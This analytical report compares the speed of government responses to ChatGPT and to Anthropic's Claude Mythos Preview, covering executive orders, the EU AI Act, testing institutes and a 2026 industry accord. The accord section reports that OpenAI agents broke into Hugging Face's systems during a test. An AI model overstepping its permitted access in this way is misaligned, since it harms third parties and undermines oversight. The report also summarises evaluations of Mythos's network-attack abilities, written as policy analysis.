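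The two shortest lags belong to the only measures in the table that kept a product off the market. OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it had satisfied the Garante, and Baidu could not open its chatbot to everyone until the authorities approved it, so both companies had a commercial reason to hurry.

The voluntary commitments have no clear date of effect because it is hard to find anything the companies started doing as a result. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that after the White House meeting in May 2023, officials asked the companies to draft the promises themselves. When Microsoft sent in its suggestions, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, returned them with instructions to add more. The companies eventually agreed to outside testing, but most were already doing it, according to the Deccan Herald.

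### A survey, then a proposed rule

The Commerce Department sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order. The recipients were companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the powerful models the order described. The department used the Defense Production Act to require answers. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented this as the first of its achievements.

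Outsiders know little about the replies, which the Act keeps confidential. The main evidence is a White House statement from the following October, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It says that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. There is no obvious reason to doubt the statement, but officials published it six days before an election and named no company.

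The survey was a single request, whereas the order called for continuing reports. On 11 September 2024 (day 651), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports regular. As the Federal Register (2024) sets it out, the process would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, a company would e-mail the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same applied to companies acquiring very large computing clusters.
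2. The bureau would send questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything that remained obscure.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau justified the rule mostly by the needs of military suppliers. It argued that manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and security software, so the government had to know which models American companies were developing and whether they were reliable and secure. This was partly an answer to critics who thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, since surveying industries that matter to defence is a normal use of the act. The argument is weaker as a reason for collecting some of the test results. The bureau said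 it needed to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon because the defence industry had to be prepared for adversaries who used such models.

The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The bureau also acknowledged that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all of those in use, so nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, the main American reporting duty still applied mostly to future models.

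Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The department had also not finalized the rule it proposed in January 2024 for cloud companies with foreign customers.

### How well agencies met their deadlines

The White House said that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, then every task due within 180 days, and then more than one hundred tasks in the first year, all on schedule.

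To check whether the tasks had been completed, researchers at Stanford looked for public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets, such as a published report or an agency's announcement. After 90 days, they could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks that the White House called complete, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. After 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. Another 11 were in progress, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence either way for the other nine. A missing document does not prove that an agency missed its deadline, and the researchers accepted that national security could justify withholding some of the information.

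The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked more closely at 13 of the order's requirements on management and staffing, all due by March 2024. It found that agencies had fully carried out all 13. These were probably among the easier tasks to finish, because the auditors chose requirements with clear expectations. Still, the checks together suggest that the fifty or so bodies involved did most of what Biden asked, roughly on time.

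But few of these tasks required developers to do anything. Agencies wrote guidelines, assessed risks to power grids and banks, gave more than 150 research teams access to computing and other AI resources, and hired over 250 AI specialists. They could do all of this on time without any AI company having to change a model.

### Revoked after 448 days

In October 2024, a week before the election, it seemed possible that the order would in practice survive a change of president. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) pointed out that agencies would have carried out most of it before a new administration could repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama official who headed the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for the winner to discard the work and start again.

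Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (day 782), hours after taking office, along with many of Biden's other orders. Biden had used emergency powers for the rules on cloud companies, so the revocation also required a formal report to Congress, which the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reproduces.

On 23 January, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American "dominance" in AI, and to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. It later issued two new ones, as the GAO notes, and these kept the post of chief AI officer that the old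 ones had required in each agency.

Axios was right that most of the order had been carried out, but the part that bound developers was the easiest to undo. Published guidelines stay useful to anyone who wants to follow them, and specialists already hired may keep their jobs, while a duty to report every quarter ends when the order is revoked. The order first placed a demand on a developer 422 days after ChatGPT's release, and Trump revoked it 360 days later, before the first quarterly report was due.

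### The testing institutes

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. Vice President Harris announced it at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had no power to demand access to a model, so it needed the developers' agreement. On 29 August 2024 (day 638), OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. According to the White House, the institute had begun testing models before release by the end of October. That month Biden issued a national security memorandum that officials described as the institute's formal charter, but no statute established the institute.

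Trump's administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 (day 916), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to examine foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Trump's AI action plan, requested in January and published in July, also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. Much of the work therefore continued even though Trump had cancelled the policy it came from. CAISI's legal position is still weak because Congress has not yet passed the bill that would authorise it.

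Britain's institute started testing sooner, probably because it took over the taskforce's staff. Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (day 568). The institute may have tested other models earlier, because developers do not always announce such tests. At the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to publish how they would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

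International enthusiasm had faded by February 2025, when both Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the third summit, in Paris. Three days later, on 14 February (day 807), the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. The institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start and was still testing unreleased models in September 2026, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

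The law that was supposed to support it has not appeared. In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. An official update on AI in September 2026 lists no such bill, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights again asked for one that month.

### The EU AI Act after the deal

The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council on 21 May (day 538). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (day 610), but its duties take effect in stages over several years.

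| Date | Day | What began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 610 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | 795 | Bans on a few uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | 976 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | 1,706 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |

In late 2023, the Deccan Herald reported that the Act would take at least 18 months to take effect after a deal, which it called "a lifetime in AI development". The duties for general-purpose models began nearly 20 months after the deal. Experts used some of this time to write a code of practice, to which the Act leaves much of the detail. They finished it only on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

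The models that prompted the rules in the last row of the table were already on the market, so GPT-4 did not have to comply until 2027, more than four years after its release.

The duties also had no real enforcement for the first year. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to change or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has sent its first binding requests for information, but these do not in themselves require a company to change a model, so it is too early to say how much difference the powers will make.

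Meanwhile the EU postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, six days before they were due to apply. The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (day 1,335) and, according to the National Law Review, moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. As a result, the rules on models, which the Parliament added in 2023, took effect well before the rules on uses that the Commission had proposed in 2021.

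Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe the Omnibus proposal as a sign that the Act's claim to be "future-proof" was already in doubt. In mid-2024 they had surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds, asking which policies were desirable and which were likely. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful depends more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical wording. The panel was small, with hardly anyone from industry, and its members answered before any of the duties applied. But their view fits the later record fairly well. Negotiators argued over which models to cover until shortly before the deal of 8 December 2023, but the rules' value now depends largely on how the Commission uses its new powers.

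### How far AI moved in the meantime

A lag of 976 days matters more if the technology changes a lot in that time. One measure of that change is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in programming, and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

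The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every D days, then over a lag of L days it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

METR has estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 (taken here as 207 days) and 131 days since 2023. The executive order's lag, L, is 334 days. At the slower rate, that is 334/207, or about 1.6 doublings, which is about a threefold increase (2^1.6 ≈ 3). The table shows the same calculation for other lags.

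| Event | Lag (days) | Growth if D = 207 | Growth if D = 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order | 120 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Biden signs the executive order | 334 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Survey reaches developers | 422 | 4 times | 9 times |
| EU duties on new models begin | 976 | 26 times | 175 times |

A lag nearly three times as long as the executive order's allows far more than three times the growth. The choice of D also matters much more over long lags. The two trends give similar results for the Italian order but differ by a factor of almost seven for the EU duties.

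Two measured models give a rough check of the formula. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a table from January 2026, lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began. The horizon grew about 61 times in the 877 days between the two releases, an average doubling time of about 148 days. Over the same period, the formula gives growth of 19 times with the slow trend and 104 times with the fast one, so the measured growth lies between them.

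These figures are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If GPT-5's value fell by the full amount, its horizon would be 171 minutes, or 49 times GPT-4's. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can often check, and models still fail half of the tasks at the stated length. The horizon does not measure danger, so a sixtyfold increase in the length of programming tasks a model can complete does not make it sixty times as likely to help with a biological weapon, or make a law sixty times less suitable.

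The growth affects measures differently depending on how officials wrote them. Altman's promise to add an age question did not become obsolete when models improved. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was designed to cover future models, and would probably have become more relevant with each release. Lists of particular uses go out of date more easily, as do assumptions about which companies can build a powerful model. The growth also means that officials who write rules around a current system are likely to enforce them against a very different one.

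### Too late or too early?

Before the AI Act was agreed, politicians and experts in Brussels were already complaining that regulation was coming too late. Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told reporters in late 2023 that lawmakers would always lag behind technology. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, feared that the text might end up "prehistorical". The best evidence for their view is that for 976 days after ChatGPT's release, neither the EU nor the United States had a law in effect that required the developer of a frontier model to assess and reduce its risks. Developers released GPT-4 and several stronger models in that time, and decided for themselves how to test them.

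It is harder to show what harm the delay did. Nobody has identified a disaster in those years that earlier duties would have prevented. Defenders of quick regulation can fairly reply that governments shouldn't wait for a disaster before writing rules to prevent one, but that doesn't show how much was lost by writing these rules in 2025.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argues that the mistake was in the other direction. He thinks ChatGPT opened a policy window before models had most of the capabilities that worried safety advocates, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control. He accepts that the risks are real, but he says advocates had to describe them vividly to win support for strict rules, and politicians remembered the dire scenarios better than the caveats. His main example is biological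 weapons. Some decision-makers came to believe the danger was more urgent than it was, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models added little to it.

Leicht adds that rules against future dangers create paperwork and obligations immediately, while nobody's life gets noticeably better. They also unite opponents. California's stricter bill failed in 2024, and the opponents who had organised against it would have their arguments ready next time. He thinks advocates should have used the window to build and protect the safety institutes, which met little resistance and would have credibility when the dangers became more concrete.

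Events after December 2024 support parts of this. Trump revoked Biden's order 48 days after the article appeared, and the American institute survived. However, in his order of 23 January 2025, Trump objected to "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and barriers to innovation, and did not mention weapons or exaggerated warnings. Biden's order had combined reports on dangerous models with measures on civil rights and labour, and this breadth may have hurt it more than its timing did. Leicht makes that point too when he warns advocates about their political alliances. It is separate from the argument about regulating too early, and the evidence for it seems better.

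Other events fit Leicht's account less well. California passed its milder law a year after the failure he describes, so the opposition did not prevent a second attempt. The institutes he favours still have no power over companies, and Britain's has waited more than two years for a law to support it.

Both sides are describing the Collingridge dilemma, in which the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control. Ojanen and colleagues see this very clearly in AI. Leicht's advice to wait assumes that the dangers will grow gradually and with some warning. He says his argument is less persuasive if capabilities jump, and that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

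The period after ChatGPT's release was evidently not the only chance to act, since in June 2026 Trump issued a new order on AI and members of Congress published their draft of a national law. Leicht doubted that the early efforts had made comprehensive legislation by 2028 much more likely. Those efforts at least gave the drafters of the FRONTIER Act a compute threshold to copy, though the bill has not passed.

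## Was the response to ChatGPT slow compared with responses to other surprises?

The US government responded more slowly to ChatGPT than to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower signed a law on science education 333 days after the launch, and President Biden took 334 days after ChatGPT's release to sign Executive Order 14110. But by then Eisenhower's government had also founded a research agency and he had signed the law that created NASA, whereas Congress had passed nothing in response to ChatGPT. The government was also much slower in 2023 than in 2026, when President Trump signed an order 56 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusual hacking abilities.

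The table compares American responses to five surprises. Here and in the rest of the section, days count from the event in question.

| Event | First senior meeting | First executive measures | First major statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Day 4 | Day 34, a presidential science adviser; day 126, the research agency ARPA | Day 298, NASA Act; day 333, education act |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Day 0 | Day 3, national emergency | Day 7, authorisation of military force; day 45, Patriot Act |
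| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Before day 0 | Day 1, emergency loan to the insurer AIG | Day 18, bank rescue; day 674, Dodd-Frank Act |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Day 155 at the latest | Day 233, voluntary commitments; day 334, Executive Order 14110 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Day 0 | Day 56, Executive Order 14409 | None |

Some of these entries are only roughly comparable. Biden's staff were meeting about AI before day 155. The Federal Reserve, which doesn't take orders from the president, made the loan to AIG. Appointing an adviser is a much smaller step than writing an order for fifty agencies.

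### Sputnik

Sputnik resembles ChatGPT in several ways. It harmed nobody and did little except send out a radio signal that amateurs could pick up. Specialists had reason to expect it, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both said in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, and the Soviet Union had announced a successful long-range missile test in August 1957. The public was still astonished. Americans were frightened by what could come next, since a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

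Eisenhower met his defence and science advisers on day 4, though not necessarily because he thought the matter was urgent. He told reporters the next day that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". The Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite, with a dog on board, on day 30. Four days later Eisenhower announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on day 52, and an American rocket exploded on its launch pad on day 63. In 2023, the release of GPT-4 similarly showed that the first surprise was not a one-off, but it came only on day 104, so governments had more time to wait and see than Eisenhower did.

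The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive on 7 February 1958. He could do this within his own department, and Congress confirmed the agency's authority five days later in a few lines of a military construction law. NASA took longer because it needed its own statute. Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency on day 180 and signed the act 118 days later. NASA took over an aeronautics research body dating from 1915, so it started with laboratories and thousands of staff.

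The National Defense Education Act paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to schools had failed for years to get it through Congress. After Sputnik they could present their proposals as a matter of defence, as the act's title did. ChatGPT helped supporters of the EU AI Act in much the same way, since they already had a draft when it was released.

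In 1958 Eisenhower, a Republican, faced a Democratic Congress, and the parties also shared power in 2023, so divided government does not explain why Congress did better in 1958. The content of the laws probably matters more. All three measures set up public bodies or handed out money, and none restricted what private companies could do. The rival in 1958 was also foreign, while the leading AI developers of 2023 were American companies that many politicians wanted to help.

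ARPA is therefore better compared with Britain's AI taskforce than with a licence for AI developers. The British government announced £100 million for the taskforce 145 days after ChatGPT's release, only 19 days slower than ARPA, counting from Sputnik's launch. Governments in 2023 seem to have been about as quick as Eisenhower's when they only had to fund something, although his government also had to build rockets.

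### What visible harm changes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 45 days to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. The law was long and contentious, but the Justice Department had wanted some of its provisions for years. Congress also gave many of the surveillance powers an expiry date, which made it easier to vote for them quickly.

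The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue for the banks 18 days later, although the House of Representatives had voted down an earlier version that week. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the signing it was planning to buy shares in the banks instead. This freedom to change plans was useful in a crisis, but it also shows how much the law left undecided.

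These cases suggest that visible harm makes Congress approve money and emergency powers very quickly, but does less to speed up regulation. After Lehman's collapse, Congress took 674 days to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial rules, even though millions of people had lost jobs or homes and Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers for most of that time. A law on frontier AI would be similar, with a powerful industry arguing over each provision. By that standard the EU, which adopted the AI Act 538 days after ChatGPT's release, was not slow, but it had started work on the law well before the surprise. By October 2024, Congress had already been slower to regulate after ChatGPT than it was after Lehman.

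### One regulator and two chatbots

A cleaner comparison is between two actions by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which used the same legal power against similar products. It acted against ChatGPT 120 days after its release. It restricted DeepSeek's chatbot on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company released R1, the model that made the chatbot famous.

On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found this wholly inadequate and ordered them at once to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Like OpenAI in 2023, DeepSeek had no recognised base in the EU, so the Garante could act alone.

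The Garante's apparent twelvefold gain in speed depends on when the count starts. Counted from the data leak of March 2023, the order against OpenAI also took ten days. By January 2025, the authority had learned what to ask, and it did not need a leak to recognise that a popular new chatbot might have trained on personal data without a legal basis. Nearly all of the time saved came from a shorter recognition lag.

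The faster order, against DeepSeek, did not necessarily achieve more. OpenAI negotiated and changed its service within a month, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had authority over it. An order is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets within the regulator's reach.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and exploit them if a user told it to. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners.

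The same day, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television.

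Two circumstances made this speed possible. Anthropic had talked to American officials about the model before announcing it, so they knew about it before 7 April. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for a meeting of their trade association. But officials in other countries were concerned too. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks three days after the announcement, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

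Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and that this fear helped draw Bessent into AI policy. The danger was much more specific than any that officials had associated with ChatGPT, and it fell within his own department's area of responsibility.

The Federal Reserve could warn banks about Anthropic's Mythos model but had no access to it for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions were already using it to look for their own weak points, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

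Britain's AI Security Institute did have access, and it published its test results within a week. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no security staff or monitoring, so the test does not show that Mythos could take over a well-defended one.

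The banks had good reason to start checking if Anthropic's figures are even roughly right. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the argument of some people who thought the alarm was exaggerated. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch, which is a fair point against the more dramatic warnings.

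### The signing that Trump called off

Officials spent the following weeks arguing about how far the government should go. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials publicly compared the idea to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. By May the draft had made the review voluntary.

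The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on Thursday 21 May (day 44). According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026), it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Accounts of who persuaded Trump differ somewhat. Frazier and Rozenshtein focus on a call that morning from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, who passed on fears that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign that also involved Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both articles include the phrase "just something doomers wanted", but Lennett attributes it to Sacks, and Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute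 it to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision.

On the other side, Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trumpist right had asked the president for mandatory testing. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order's opponents were working against their own interests. They argued that without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules, and a serious attack would then push the government into much harsher measures.

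Trump signed the order on 2 June (day 56), twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the text was almost the same as the draft that *Politico* had published on 22 May. The main change was that the government would get models for up to 30 days instead of 90. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The objections therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks, but they also cut the review period by two-thirds.

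### How the 30-day review works

Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences and required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Section 3 deals with new models. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. Banks, utilities or software companies could then repair their systems before the public gets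 the model.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, which may be well before a public release. If the scheme had applied to Mythos, officials could have started work on 8 March, a month before Anthropic's partners got the model. Under the 90-day draft, they could have started on 7 January, provided the model was ready by then.

A developer can also skip the whole process. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for AI models. The May draft already contained this sentence, so the people who stopped the signing feared something the text expressly ruled out. Their fear still had some basis, because large customers or government buyers might come to expect the review, which would make it hard for developers to refuse.

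The shorter period is more practical because fewer models would be under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers once released six models within three months. If all six had qualified, a 90-day review would have left about six models under examination at any time, and a 30-day review about two. Testing a model within 30 days also seems feasible, since the British institute published its results on Mythos within a week of the announcement, though it may have had the model for longer. Repairing thousands of flaws takes more time, but the partners can continue after the government's review ends.

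Critics worried more about how partners would be chosen. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use the power to choose partners against companies they were in dispute with. At the time, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic was challenging that in court. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

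### A framework finished on time but not published

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said on Monday 3 August that they had met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirms that an official called the framework final. But the White House would not disclose what was in it or when companies would start to use it. The tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public.

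Officials presented the framework to the main AI companies the next day, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, pieced together some of its contents from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees would have only limited use of it. If this is right, the government would also restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally, which Biden's order did not attempt.

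Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be outside the framework. Their developers disagree about whether this helps them. It spares them a delay, but customers might prefer a closed model that the government has examined. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry U.S. officials most.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson heads, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a licensing regime in effect. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had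 still not published it.

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the tests. It is harder to justify keeping the public from knowing how long a review lasts or who carries it out. The secrecy also means that only a small group can tell whether the framework was complete on 1 August.

### The accord of September 2026

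In July, during a test, many of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, after several companies disclosed similar incidents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) sets out the four measures that each company promised:

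- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump's AI "constitution" contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

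The accord succeeds the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023, and four companies signed both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also compares the two. The new promises are better in one respect. The earlier ones were mostly about what companies would do, whereas the new ones include an outside auditor and a board committee that could at least notice if a company did not do it.

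The companies signed the accord on the day of the meeting, but they and officials did not agree on much of the timetable until 3 December, 65 days later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also aim to meet by then. If the companies keep to these dates, the accord will take about four months to have much effect.

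This mild response to an actual intrusion does not fit the pattern of 2001 and 2008, probably because the damage was too limited. The July incident hit a technology company and did not deprive the public of money or services. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) does connect the breaches with growing pressure from agencies that enforce existing law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and a new White House task force is considering how current liability rules apply to them. As in 2023, the measures with legal force rest on powers that agencies already had.

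### Have governments become faster?

Trump signed his order about six times as quickly after Mythos as Biden signed his after ChatGPT. The two orders are very different, however.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days after the event | 334 | 56 |
| Subject | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, civil rights, jobs, privacy and more | Mainly cyberattacks |
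| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set a better rule | Those the NSA selects with classified tests |
| What developers must do | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and the text rules out licensing |

The two orders differ in ambition from their opening words. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and then turns to fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and national security. Trump's order opens with praise for the industry and a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A short order that covers one danger and imposes no duties on companies gives agencies less to argue about, and lawyers do not have to find a statute that lets the president impose such duties.

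The voluntary commitments of 2023 are a fairer comparison. The White House obtained them 78 days after its first meeting with the chief executives. In 2026 the order came 56 days after the meeting with the bankers, but it only told officials to design a voluntary arrangement, which they finished 116 days after the meeting. By this measure, the decision lag has not shrunk. The 2026 framework is harder to operate because officials have to test unreleased models, but they already had agreements with several developers for this kind of testing, which the Commerce Department had announced earlier that year.

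Officials did become much faster at recognizing an important new model. In 2023 the White House took three to four months to make AI a priority, and in 2026 senior officials were warning banks on the first day. Experience since ChatGPT probably contributed, because officials no longer needed a demonstration to believe that a new model could matter. Anthropic contributed at least as much, because it briefed them in advance and itself described the danger. OpenAI, by contrast, had not expected much of ChatGPT.

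It is less clear how much the standing test bodies helped. Such bodies may do more to keep a response proportionate than to start one. The British institute had tracked AI hacking abilities since 2023, and without it the public would have had little to go on in that first week except Anthropic's own claims. But Bessent called the bankers together before the institute had published anything. In the United States, Trump's order gives the leading role to the NSA rather than the American institute, and the May draft did not list the institute's parent department, Commerce, among those to consult.

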